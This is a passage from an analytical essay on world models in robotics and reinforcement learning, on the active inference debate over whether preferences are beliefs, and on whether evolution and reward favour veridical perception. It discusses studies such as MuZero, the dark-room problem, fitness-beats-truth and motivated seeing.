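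Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *World-in-World*, which used video generators as world models for simulated robots. In one task, the robot had to move around to identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded 50% of the time without a world model, 58% with Wan2.1, a standard video generator, and 63% after Wan2.1 had further training on how actions change the view. High visual quality did not guarantee success, which tracked "controllability" much more closely. The paper measured controllability by how closely the predicted images matched the real ones, and visual quality by how much people would like the pictures. The result therefore favours models that accurately predict the consequences of action over those that only produce good-looking videos.

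It is still hard to say how much a predictive model helps a robot in general. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 benchmarks and found only 11 that explicitly compare robots that use a world model with robots that map observations directly to actions. Only four benchmarks turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result.

### The cost when goals change

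A model that fits one set of goals can fail when the goals change. Suppose the animal from the earlier example needs more protein, so nuts are now worth 8 instead of 4. The trip is really worth 3.6, but the animal still values it at 2.4 because its model leaves out nuts. If the animal could get 3 by staying where it is, it would wrongly stay.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. In this example, two value functions are enough. When berries and nuts are both worth 4, any model that puts the total probability of food at 60% works. If the model must also give the right answer when nuts are worth 8, it has to put berries and nuts at exactly 30% each. So an agent with many different goals, or goals that change often, has more reason to learn the true model.

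A change in attitude to risk can have the same effect. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model with no randomness can correctly predict the average value of the next step even in a random world. Such a model could treat the gamble as always paying 0.5, which is good enough for an agent that wants the highest average. But an agent that will starve tonight without at least 3 units of food needs to know that the gamble offers a 10% chance of survival, and under this model that chance is zero.

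MuZero has a related weakness even when its goal stays the same. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on pole balancing, lunar landing and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted value well over short horizons for actions the agents often took, but less accurately for less familiar actions. The researchers then had the agents search without the learned habits that normally guide MuZero's planning. This worked to some degree in pole balancing but failed completely in the other two tasks, although the same kind of search worked with a true model. MuZero's habits normally keep the search close to familiar actions, where its model is more reliable, but an agent with a new goal might need unfamiliar ones.

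Tschantz and colleagues accept that a more exhaustive model might help when a new task requires new patterns of movement. They expect action-oriented models to do well when the new task reuses old patterns, as in going from walking to running. How hard it is to adapt to a change also depends on whether the model is wrong about something or leaves it out. If the chemical became toxic, the bacterium could learn more about running down the gradient by trying it. But if it had to return to a place, it would need a different model, because its current one has no variable for position and no amount of experience would add one.

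One way to limit this problem is to keep a reusable model of the world alongside a model of the current task. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, describe a simulated rodent that has to visit the three corridors of a W-shaped maze in a fixed order: centre, left, centre, right. It learns one map of the physical maze and another of the task. The task map contains the centre corridor twice, because the rodent's next turn depends on which side it has just come from. The physical map remains correct when the visiting order changes, and the same model can also learn tasks in which the order switches from time to time.

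## Whether a preference can be a kind of belief

Tschantz and colleagues described their simulated bacterium's preference for positive gradients as a false belief. Most philosophers would call it a desire, which can be unfulfilled but not false. If the philosophers are right, an agent can have any preference without misrepresenting anything, as long as it keeps its preferences separate from its beliefs.

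### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world calls for changing the world. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective then writes down "butter", the mistake is in the record.

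According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, people need both beliefs and desires to act. For example, believing that there is water in the tap doesn't move someone to drink unless they are thirsty. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, add that on this theory desires don't reduce to beliefs and only desires have motivational force.

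In *Beyond desire* (2020), Andy Clark rejects the division between belief and desire, arguing that a single construct can play both roles. He writes about *predictive processing*, a family of theories that includes active inference and holds that the brain works by reducing the errors in its predictions. On this view, someone who wants a glass of water predicts that they are drinking one, then removes the error in that prediction by drinking. If they had instead given up the prediction because of the evidence, it would have worked as a belief. *Hierarchical Active Inference* describes active inference as having no separate representation of an outcome's value, because that value is part of the prior beliefs.

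### The dark-room problem

If an agent's only aim is to avoid prediction errors, it should prefer places that are easy to predict, such as a dark, silent room where almost nothing unexpected happens. The *dark-room problem* is to explain why people don't look for such a room and stay there. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the problem to a 1992 remark by the mathematician David Mumford, who compared perfect prediction to nirvana and did not mean it as an objection. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the problem in 2012 in the form of a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

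Getting hungry in a dark room gives an agent that cares only about prediction error no reason to leave, because hunger is easy to predict, as Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem*. They quote Klein's forecast for someone lying in the room with their eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Friston answers that the agent's model also contains predictions about the agent itself. An agent that expects to be fed, warm and somewhere interesting would find a dark room surprising. Sun and Firestone accept that such predictions would make the agent leave the room, but they doubt that this explains much. They compare the explanation to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that such claims are either false or so flexible that they fit any behaviour. The explanation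 "We dance because we predict that we won't stay still" has the same fault.

The comparison is fair when a theorist adds a prediction after seeing the behaviour, but less fair when the theorist fixes the model's predictions in advance. For example, an agent whose model gives 37°C a high probability should warm itself at 35°C and cool itself at 39°C, and an experimenter can check both.

### Controlled optimism

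Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that an agent's predictions must be biased towards good outcomes. The body predicts adequate blood glucose even during a famine, and the resulting errors drive the search for food. Some of these predictions are innate, and agents acquire others through habit or from parents and peers. A hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily have higher precision than the expectation of a full stomach.

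Evidence limits the optimism. Van de Cruys and colleagues give the example of placebo treatments, which work through confident expectations of relief. But people who expect too much are soon disappointed, and then have less confidence in their later expectations. Direction of fit is therefore "a constant negotiation" that depends on precision. Their example is a child who sees herself as a maths whiz. Her expectation works as a goal while it resists the evidence, and as a belief if she finds out that she isn't very good at maths and revises it.

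Plenty of children find out that they are bad at maths and still want to be good at it. On this account, though, the girl's goal disappears when she becomes realistic about her ability, unless she has a second state to hold it.

Controlled optimism also reduces accuracy. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs as an optimal mixture of prior optimism and sensory evidence. If the optimism is about the present, the evidence limits the preference bias without removing it, as in the temperature example.

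In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that the reply reintroduces desire under another name. To be optimistic is to predict that what you want will happen. Predicting a feast with friends is optimistic for most people, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, where every bodily prediction comes true. Most people would still want to leave, so the theory has to add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, which we already knew people wanted.

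A defender who dropped the word "optimistic" and relied on high precision alone could not pick out the predictions that count as preferences, because people are often confident about things they don't want. Suppose you are going out for the evening and you and your friends confidently predict that you will drink too much. If confident predictions fulfil themselves, yours should make you drink more, and your friends should encourage you so that theirs comes true. In practice you might bring less cash or ask them to keep an eye on you.

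Van de Cruys and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that precise *proprioceptive* predictions have a special role in moving the body. This explains why someone who forecasts a stock-market crash doesn't cause one. It helps less with the drinking example, because a detailed forecast of the evening includes your own arm lifting the glass. The theory has to distinguish forecasting a movement from intending it, and direction of fit was meant to mark that difference.

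### Leaving out of curiosity

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, offer a different answer to the dark-room problem. Expected free energy includes an information-gain term, so an agent that minimises expected free energy will accept some surprise now to be less uncertain later. They say that this term arises naturally from the mathematics and isn't "bolted on ad hoc", but Millidge disagreed with that claim in a thesis a year later.

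Sun and Firestone object that the reply doesn't specify how far ahead agents look, and that people do many things that teach them little, such as replaying a favourite song or taking a last trip when terminally ill. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, but they regard such behaviour as rare and point to testable models of eye movements and learning.

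Curiosity explains why an agent would open the door, but not why an agent that knows exactly where the kitchen is would go there when hungry. To do that, it needs a preference for food.

### Whether one prediction can do both jobs

Klein mainly questions what makes an agent act on a prediction instead of dropping it. A thirsty person can remove the prediction error by drinking, or by ceasing to predict that they will drink, which may be easier. One solution is to make "I drink when I'm thirsty" immune to evidence, but people revise it, for instance when the water is contaminated or they are fasting.

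Junker and colleagues report that Klein later developed this into a dilemma. The predictions behind action have to resist evidence, or a long spell of thirst would count as evidence that one doesn't drink when thirsty. They also have to change when the agent learns that an action is no longer worthwhile. Writing every exception into the prediction would take an almost endless list, and some exceptions, such as religious fasts, have to be learned. A Humean agent just stops wanting the water. Klein draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "any values can go with any credences".

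Klein also reports a worry from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. Many predictive theorists hold that people perceive whatever their brain's best current hypothesis predicts. If people also act by predicting the goal state, then they act because they hallucinate having reached the goal, which Klein calls absurd.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, raises a separate objection about speed. In the standard version of the theory, only prediction errors travel up through the brain. Suppose you open your front door and find an elephant. If the error signal means only "wrong", your brain has to try one guess after another, and survival often depends on speed, as when a lion approaches. If the signal carries the full difference between what you expected and what is there, it takes as much bandwidth as a picture of the elephant, so sending only the error saves nothing. This is a good challenge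 to the claim that error signals are efficient, but it applies to perception as much as to motivation, so it would not show that preferences and beliefs are different.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue more directly that beliefs and preferences are distinct. In these models precision is zero-sum, meaning that giving more weight to a prediction gives less to the evidence against it. In the earlier hand example, the estimate could therefore be an accurate belief or a strong goal, but not both at once.

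If something unexpectedly disturbs someone's arm as they reach for a mug, they can correct the movement on the way, so they seem to be tracking where the arm is while wanting it to be elsewhere. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for speech. A defender of the view that preferences are beliefs might put the goal and the estimate at different levels of the brain's hierarchy. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish belief from desire, but an agent with the goal at one level and the estimate at another would still have two separate states.

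A broader objection is that people can want a lottery win without expecting it, and expect a tax bill without wanting it. Wanting and expecting also call for different kinds of learning. After a wrong prediction, an agent usually finds out what the right one would have been, but after a bad action it may learn only that things went badly, and has to experiment to find out what would have gone better.

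A defender of active inference can reply that *belief* is a technical term for a probability distribution. A goal is a belief only in this sense, so a person can want to win the lottery without expecting to win in the ordinary sense. The defender can add that perception and action work together in a living animal, so a general theory should describe both, even if the brain uses separate mechanisms for them.

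This reply works, but it removes what made the theory radical. If any probability distribution counts as a belief, then calling a preference a belief does not settle its direction of fit, meaning whether it should match the world or the world should be changed to match it.

### Two theories with one vocabulary

Junker and colleagues agree that a probability distribution has no direction of fit of its own, and that its direction depends on how the agent uses and updates it. On this basis, they divide predictive processing into two theories. In the *optimistic* theory, stubborn predictions drive action and there is only one kind of state. In the *preference* theory, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, agents choose plans by expected free energy and store their preferences in a separate array. The 2015 paper calls these preferences prior beliefs, but Junker and colleagues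 argue that they function as desires.

Their example is an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it comes to believe it will see blue everywhere, but it still prefers red.

Such an agent can leave the dark room without any false belief. Suppose it prefers to find food with probability 0.95. It correctly expects no food if it stays and a 50% chance of food if it leaves. These accurate predictions give staying a KL divergence of 3.00 from its preferences and leaving one of 0.83, so on this basis alone it leaves 90% of the time.

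Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They think models of motor control don't need desires, but models of decision-making contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. They simulated an agent that left a dark room for different reasons. The models can also be more fine-grained than everyday talk of desire, since they distinguish a drive for information from a drive for reward.

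There is also a mathematical reason not to treat a preference as a fact about the future. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* considers an agent that draws a goal at random from its desired distribution, without considering whether it can reach that goal, and then infers which action would lead to it. Suppose an animal's desired distribution gives honey 90% and berries 10%. One path leads to honey 1% of the time and otherwise to nothing, and the other always leads to berries. The animal will take the honey path 90% of the time and eat on about 11% of its trips. To do better, it has to weigh how much it wants each food against how likely it is to get it.

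### Parsimony or completeness

Storing preferences separately from beliefs isn't enough if the agent updates both in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 method by Sajid and colleagues in which agents learn to prefer whatever they observe most often. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary observation each of its goal and of an obstacle, then meets the obstacle eight times and the goal twice. Its preference for the obstacle is now 9/12, or 75%. In the 2021 simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal did learn to seek obstacles out. Junker and colleagues compare this to a diner who orders at random, notices they have eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it must be their favourite.

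They conclude that predictive processing cannot be both parsimonious and complete. If it keeps to one kind of state and one learning rule, it fails to explain how people's values change independently of their expectations. Adding desires with their own learning rule would explain this, but would make the theory look much more like reinforcement learning.

The contaminated water isn't the best case for a special learning rule, because a planning agent that prefers health can learn by ordinary Bayesian updating that the water causes illness, and stop drinking it without changing its basic preferences. Likewise, the diner could have a fixed preference for pleasant tastes and learn which dishes provide them. But the fixed preference then acts as a reward signal, so this solution isn't parsimonious either.

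Others still hope to do without the division. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls it unnecessary and defines desire as an inference that starts from the agent's general emotional state and ends with the precision of particular plans. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, find promising the idea that the brain prioritises certain predictions. Junker and colleagues would ask what sets the priorities, because if people adjust precision to suit their aims, the explanation already assumes that they have aims.

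Their argument from ties is weaker. They say that an agent with only predictions could not choose between two equally attractive options, like the donkey that starves between two bales of hay. They dismiss random noise as a solution because it would mean the options were never really equal. But an agent can rate two options as equal and then pick one at random, which breaks the tie without changing the ratings.

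The free energy principle doesn't settle whether a preference can be a kind of belief. Some of its supporters infer from it that goals and rewards don't really exist, a view called the "desert landscape". As Junker and colleagues note, the principle may mean only that any lasting system can be described *as if* it minimised free energy. On that reading, the principle leaves open what mechanisms the system contains, and some of them could be desires.

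### Different minds that make the same choices

It can be hard to tell from behaviour how much of a choice comes from belief and how much from desire. A standard decision-maker multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a higher probability can make up for a lower utility.

Suppose two animals are each deciding whether to search a clearing for food. Both get 0 for staying and lose 1 on a wasted trip. Animal A thinks there is a 25% chance of food and values it at 3. Animal B thinks the chance is 50% and values food at 1. Both are therefore indifferent between searching and staying. They then sniff for the scent from the earlier foraging example, which is present 80% of the time when there is food and 20% of the time when there is none.

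| | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of food before sniffing | 25% | 50% |
| Value of finding food | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of food after scent | 57% | 80% |
| Choice after scent | Search | Search |
| Probability of food after no scent | 8% | 20% |
| Choice after no scent | Stay | Stay |

Further evidence won't distinguish A from B if both interpret it in the same way. B starts with three times A's odds of food, but A values food three times as much as B does, so the two differences always cancel out.

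Control as inference similarly allows a preference to be exchanged for a belief. An agent with no rewards, just a habit of gambling 68% of the time and a false belief that it will probably win, would act exactly like the earlier agent that conditioned on success. An observer could explain this behavior with or without attributing a desire to win.

### The complete class theorem

Active inference researchers sometimes justify describing behaviour in terms of prior beliefs by appealing to the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. By this theorem, given the payoffs, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior under certain conditions, which are met whenever the numbers of states, observations and actions are finite.

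With animal A's payoffs, the rule "search only if you smell the scent" earns 2.4 on average when there is food and −0.2 when there is none. It is admissible, and it is the best rule for any prior probability of food between 8% and 57%. The opposite rule, "search only if you don't smell the scent", earns 0.6 and −0.8. It does worse in both states, so no prior can justify it with these payoffs.

The theorem shows that one can describe any admissible behaviour as that of a Bayesian agent with some prior. But more than one prior may fit, and an animal can follow the rule without representing any prior. The theorem also takes the payoffs as given, so it doesn't turn them into beliefs. If food were worth 6 instead of 3, the same rule would be best for priors between 4% and 40%. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that preferences are beliefs.

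### How to tell belief from desire

The two animals are easy to tell apart outside the original choice. If they could talk, A would say before sniffing that the chance of food was 25%, and B would say 50%. With human subjects, an experimenter can discourage insincere reports by rewarding accurate ones.

Bets can measure belief without language. Before sniffing, the animals could choose between a bet that gives them a token if the clearing contains food and a lottery that gives them the same token 40% of the time. A should choose the lottery and B should choose the bet. The token must be worth the same to them whether or not there is food, or their choices will again reflect desire as well as belief.

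An experimenter can also change the goal without changing the evidence. Suppose the experimenter replaces any food in the clearing with a treat that both animals value at 2. If neither sniffs, A now expects to lose 0.25 by searching and should stay, while B expects to gain 0.5 and should go.

Adding bets to the earlier feeding test could show whether one state serves as both belief and desire. If an animal has separate beliefs and desires, its bets on where food is should stay the same once it is full. If a single prediction serves as both, the bets should change too.

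Yon and colleagues find evidence in addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder that preferences and beliefs are separate states. Some people with an addiction feel strongly compelled to take a drug they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe have no effect. In these cases, people want something without expecting it to be pleasant or useful. This is less of a problem for a theory that equates wanting a drug with predicting that one will take it, because someone with an addiction may well predict that. A harder case is someone who expects to relapse but wants not to, and gives a friend their money to prevent it.

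## Whether selection and reward favour veridical perception

An animal with separate beliefs and desires could still have evolved to see the world falsely, if false perceptions helped its ancestors survive. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks this happened to us. His *interface theory of perception* compares what we see to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be far apart on the hard drive, and showing their real locations would make the desktop harder to use. On this theory, even space and time may belong to our interface rather than to the world.

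### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

A group that includes Hoffman supports the theory with a theorem. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, consider animals that take turns choosing between territories. An animal doesn't sense a territory's state directly. It has a percept, and it knows how common each state is, how often each state causes each percept, and how much fitness each state offers. They compare two strategies:

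- *Truth*: for each percept, find the single most probable state and look up its payoff. Choose the percept with the highest result.
- *Fitness-only*: for each percept, average the payoffs of all the possible states, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Choose the percept with the highest average.

Payoffs can't be negative but are otherwise unrestricted. They don't have to rise with the quantity of a resource, since both too little and too much water kill.

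Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two percepts:

| Food | Payoff | Probability given percept 1 | Probability given percept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 20 | 8% | 20% |
| Good | 4 | 69% | 20% |
| Fair | 3 | 23% | 60% |

The Truth strategy interprets percept 1 as good food and percept 2 as fair food, so it chooses percept 1 and earns 5 on average. The Fitness-only strategy accounts for the 20% chance of excellent food, so it chooses percept 2 and earns 6.6.

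If the two strategies favour different percepts, Fitness-only earns more and eventually drives Truth to extinction. The theorem gives this a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts and the probability is taken over all possible payoffs and priors. This lower bound is 78% for 10 percepts and 98% for 100.

These percentages are a poor guide to real environments because the proof counts the ways in which both strategies could pick the same percept as if their choices were unrelated. The choices are related, since both strategies use the same posterior and payoffs. If each percept identifies the state almost exactly, the average payoff is close to the payoff of the most probable state, and the strategies will usually agree. The count also contains an error, since it gives a probability of agreement of 2 when there are two percepts. The correct figure for unrelated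 choices is 1/n, which would make the result stronger.

The labels are also misleading. Fitness-only needs the correct posterior over states of the world, so it relies on more accurate information than Truth, which discards everything except the most probable state. An animal that forms a veridical posterior and then weighs it by its preferences is using the Fitness-only strategy. The theorem shows that acting on a single best guess can lower fitness, which is a good argument against certainty equivalence in general but not an argument for false perception.

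Prakash and colleagues would reply that they gave both strategies a posterior only to compare them on equal terms, and that they reject the idea that perception is inference about the objective world. The published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* accordingly states the theorem as conditional on the assumption that perception is this kind of inference. The theorem therefore challenges people who hold that assumption, but they can accept the result and keep the assumption by saying that animals use the whole posterior.

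### A percept tuned to payoff

Interface theory has a better argument when an animal can tell only a few things apart. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch best in moderately salty water. Suppose there are 11 levels of salt and the payoffs for laying eggs, from the freshest pool to the saltiest, are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0.

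A frog with only two percepts could use them to track the amount of salt, seeing levels 1 to 6 as red and 7 to 11 as green. Red pools would be worth 11 on average and green ones 9.2, so the colours would hardly help it choose between pools. If it instead saw levels 4 to 8 as green and all others as red, green pools would be worth 17.6 on average and red ones 4.

The frog also has to eat, though, and its prey prefer fresh water. Let the payoff for feeding be 20 at the freshest level and fall by 2 per level. The table gives the average payoff when the frog chooses between two pools at random levels:

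| What the frog's percepts distinguish | Laying eggs | Feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Less salt (1–6) and more salt (7–11) | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Good for eggs (4–8) and bad for eggs | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Low (1–3), middle (4–8) and high (9–11) | 13.9 | 13.5 |

The percept tuned to eggs is useless for feeding. A frog that feeds and lays eggs equally often gets about the same payoff with either pair of percepts, and the more often it feeds, the more it benefits from perceiving the amount. The last row shows that a third percept nearly removes the conflict between the two goals. So the advantage of tuning perception to payoff depends on having very few percepts and very few goals.

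The egg-tuned percept isn't false either, in the sense used so far. It correctly represents very fresh and very salty pools as bad for eggs, but omits the difference between them. As the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* points out, our inability to detect X-rays is a limitation of perception, not evidence that it is non-veridical.

### One perceptual system for many goals

Berke and colleagues tested what happens as the number of goals increases. In their simulations, a resource came in 11 amounts, and each agent had a fixed mapping from those amounts to two colours. They call a mapping veridical if it preserves order, so that every amount mapped to one colour is smaller than every amount mapped to the other. This definition is narrower than "matching the world", and only about 1% of possible mappings meet it.

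Each simulation started with 1,000 agents that had random mappings. In each generation, the agents made 100 choices from 2 to 11 options. An agent always knew which payoff function applied and chose the colour that was better on average under that function. It could therefore change its behaviour with its goal, but not what it saw. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, and each of the 11 colours in an offspring's mapping had a 0.1% chance of flipping.

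Berke and colleagues varied the number of payoff functions across nine values and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each value. They excluded functions that only rise or only fall, because a mapping tuned to such payoffs automatically preserves order.

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which a veridical mapping became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
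| 2,000 | 97% |

With 2,000 functions, 82% of all the agents in the final generation split the amounts as evenly as possible, 5 to 6.

Many of the 200 goals were alike, because Berke and colleagues drew the functions at random. In a second set of simulations, they used only two functions and varied how much these overlapped. Two goals were enough to favour veridical mappings if the functions differed enough. Veridical mappings won in 10% of simulations when the overlap was above 99%, in 91% when it was about half, and in all of them when it was about a tenth.

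The result holds only if similar amounts have similar payoffs. If payoffs varied randomly with amount, preserving order would be useless. The animal must also have more goals than perceptual dimensions, since otherwise it could devote each dimension to one goal. Berke and colleagues accept that interface theory might describe a dung beetle's perception.

The argument's most important condition is that perception stays the same when goals change. If the frog's vision could change whenever the frog became hungry, it could have one interface for feeding and another for laying eggs. Berke and colleagues argue only that if goals can't change perception, then having many goals favours veridical perception.

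### Replies and a general result

In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh had considered whether a system that serves more goals would become more truthful. They saw "no principled reason" why it would, but left the question open until someone modelled it. Prakash and colleagues also anticipate an objection about changing payoffs. They reply that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage however quickly the payoffs change. This is correct, but it is about how an animal should use its percepts. The theorem takes the mapping from world to percept as given, while Berke and colleagues asked which mapping would evolve.

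Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version of their result. Suppose that an animal has one fixed mapping and has to estimate the payoff of what it perceives. The cost of giving two states the same percept then depends on how differently the animal's tasks treat them:

σ²(w₁,w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

Here f is a task's payoff function and E is an average over tasks, weighted by their importance. For laying eggs, salt levels 3 and 9 both give the frog a payoff of 10, so if it only laid eggs it could confuse them without losing anything. For feeding, the payoffs are 16 and 4. If the two tasks matter equally, σ² is (0 + 144)/2, or 72, and the frog loses a lot of payoff by confusing the levels.

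Selection therefore favours what Dalla Riva calls *ecological veridicality*, preserving exactly the distinctions that an animal's tasks require, as far as its capacity allows. With a single task this gives Hoffman's interfaces, and with many varied tasks it gives what Berke and colleagues found. Value-equivalent models showed the same pattern, with each added goal ruling out more false models. The result shows which differences in the world an animal will be able to detect, but not that its experience *resembles* the world, because swapping the labels on percepts carries no penalty in Dalla Riva's framework.

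Dalla Riva also takes up Anderson's 2015 objection to interface theory. An animal that perceives only payoff can tell that its salt level is bad, but not whether it needs more salt or less. To correct the problem, it has to know which, even if regulating salt is its only goal.

### Exaggerating a danger

None of these cases involves a clearly false percept. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of one. In it, a prey animal perceives a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, flees sooner and survives.

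Seeing a threat at 30 feet as 20 feet away helps an animal that always flees at 20 feet. But an animal that saw the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would be just as safe, and could also use its estimate to judge whether it had time to reach its young. So evolution is most likely to favour this kind of error when it can change perception more easily than the response.

The example is also awkward support for active inference, because the animal overestimates a danger rather than something it wants. If anything, serious threats should make perception pessimistic. The same comment mentions a 2019 paper by Adrienne Prettyman on real inaccuracies in human spatial vision, but those inaccuracies help people tell things apart and don't involve wishes.

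### Reward and the precision of the senses

Experiments can test whether goals change perception within a lifetime. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (*Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, 2023) studied how people see the tilt of striped patches. Nearly horizontal and vertical edges are the most common in natural scenes, and people see them most precisely. This makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad, but less so if mistakes about rare stimuli are worse.

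Participants saw two patches and chose the more diagonal one. In the *accuracy* condition, every correct choice earned the same amount. In the *reward* condition, they earned more the closer their chosen patch was to 45 degrees, whether or not they had chosen correctly. The mixture of patches was the same in both conditions. Schaffner and colleagues modelled precision as:

J(s) ∝ k × f(s)^q

J(s) is the precision for tilt s, f(s) is how common that tilt is, k is the total amount of resources, and q is how strongly precision is weighted towards common tilts. The theory predicts a lower q in the reward condition, where moving some precision to the rare diagonals increases reward.

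In the first experiment, 25 people trained in both conditions on different days. As predicted, their accuracy improved more for diagonal patches than for nearly horizontal or vertical ones in the reward condition, compared with the accuracy condition. In the reward condition, q fell by 0.29 (± 0.15) and k didn't change. Horizontal and vertical patches were about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones, so a fall of this size reduces their advantage in precision by about 30%.

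This could still have been a change in how people made decisions. So, before and after training, participants did a separate task in which they rotated a patch to match one they had just seen. They didn't know there would be a second round. After training in the reward condition, their settings became less variable for diagonal patches and slightly more variable for the others. In the second experiment, 61 people trained with patches in only two of four places on the screen, and the change appeared only in those two places. Early visual areas process different parts of the visual field separately, so this suggests that the change happened there rather than in a general decision strategy.

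The effects in the matching task were modest, at less than twice their margins of uncertainty. But the theory also explains why the change should happen early. Schaffner and colleagues trained neural networks on the same task and then froze the early layers of those trained for accuracy. These networks could not earn as much reward as ones whose early layers had adapted, however large their later layers were, because later processing can't recover information that an earlier stage has lost.

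This weakens the premise that perception is completely inflexible, but it doesn't revive interface theory. Participants' average errors in the matching task shrank after training in both conditions. Schaffner and colleagues also analysed the case where payoff peaks at a middle quantity, as with the frog's eggs. In their solution, the agent still estimates the quantity itself and then compares the estimate with the ideal. Its estimates are slightly less precise near the ideal, where errors barely change the payoff.

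Reward can also lead people to allocate perceptual precision poorly. *Intrinsic rewards guide visual resource allocation via reinforcement learning* reports experiments that manipulated how confident people felt in their judgements of different stimuli. People put more of their visual resources into the stimuli they felt they were good at judging, which improved those judgements and made the others worse. Their overall accuracy fell because of this poor allocation, rather than because they saw what they hoped to see.

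### Wanting to see a face

Research on *motivated seeing* studies the idea that people see what they want to see. In one experiment, 30 people in a brain scanner looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene, and judged which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet on which it would be. The participant won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. The bet's outcome depended on the actual picture, not on the participant's answer, and each correct answer earned another 10 cents. A participant whose teammate bet on a scene therefore had a reason to hope the scene was stronger, but nothing to gain by saying so when it wasn't.

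Participants still reported more scenes when a teammate had bet on a scene. When an opponent made the bet, the payoffs were reversed and participants leaned away from the category the opponent had bet on. Simply reading the word "scene" therefore can't explain the effect, which had a combined coefficient of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.28). The more biased participants earned less money (r = −0.49). Another 28 people showed the same pattern outside the scanner.

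The researchers used a *drift-diffusion model* to separate what people saw from how they responded. The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that moves between two boundaries, one for each answer. A preference could start the total closer to one boundary or add a little to each new piece of evidence. A head start of 2 units is still 2 units after 20 steps, whereas an extra 0.2 per step adds up to 4. The two biases therefore affect fast and slow answers differently, and researchers can estimate both from people's choices and response times.

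The researchers interpreted a head start as a response bias and a faster build-up of evidence as a perceptual bias. A model with both biases fitted best. The estimates were 0.051 (95% credible interval −0.003 to 0.105) for the head start and 0.092 (0.015 to 0.168) for the build-up.

Brain activity seemed to support the distinction. When a classifier was used to read face and scene patterns from visual areas, its output was biased towards whichever category the participant wanted, although the confidence interval only just excluded zero. This neural bias correlated with the bias in people's answers (r = 0.69) and was associated with the build-up rather than the head start. The head start was associated with activity that began before the picture appeared, in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* reviews further evidence that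 motivation biases perception and action through distinct neural systems.

For active inference, though, the labels "response" and "perceptual" don't quite fit. If the running total represents the odds of a scene against a face, its starting point is the prior odds. The hungry animal with the inflated prior for food would show a head start, even though its *belief* about the world had changed. So a head start could come from a habit of answering or from a biased prior, and we can't distinguish the two with the drift-diffusion model.

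### Firestone and Scholl's objections

In 2016 the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that there was no good evidence that desires, or any other higher-level states, alter perception. Hundreds of studies had reported such effects, but a few recurring problems could explain them. Berke and colleagues, who include Scholl, summarise the main ones:

- *Task demands*: participants guess what the experimenter expects. People wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, but the effect disappears if the experimenter gives them another reason for the backpack.
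- *Judgement*: people may report a conclusion about what they see rather than how it looks.
- *Memory*: a motive may change what people remember instead of what they saw.
- *Low-level differences*: the pictures may differ in something simple, such as brightness, that happens to go with the factor under study.

They also complained that researchers looked only for effects their theory predicted, and rarely checked that the effects were absent where it predicted none.

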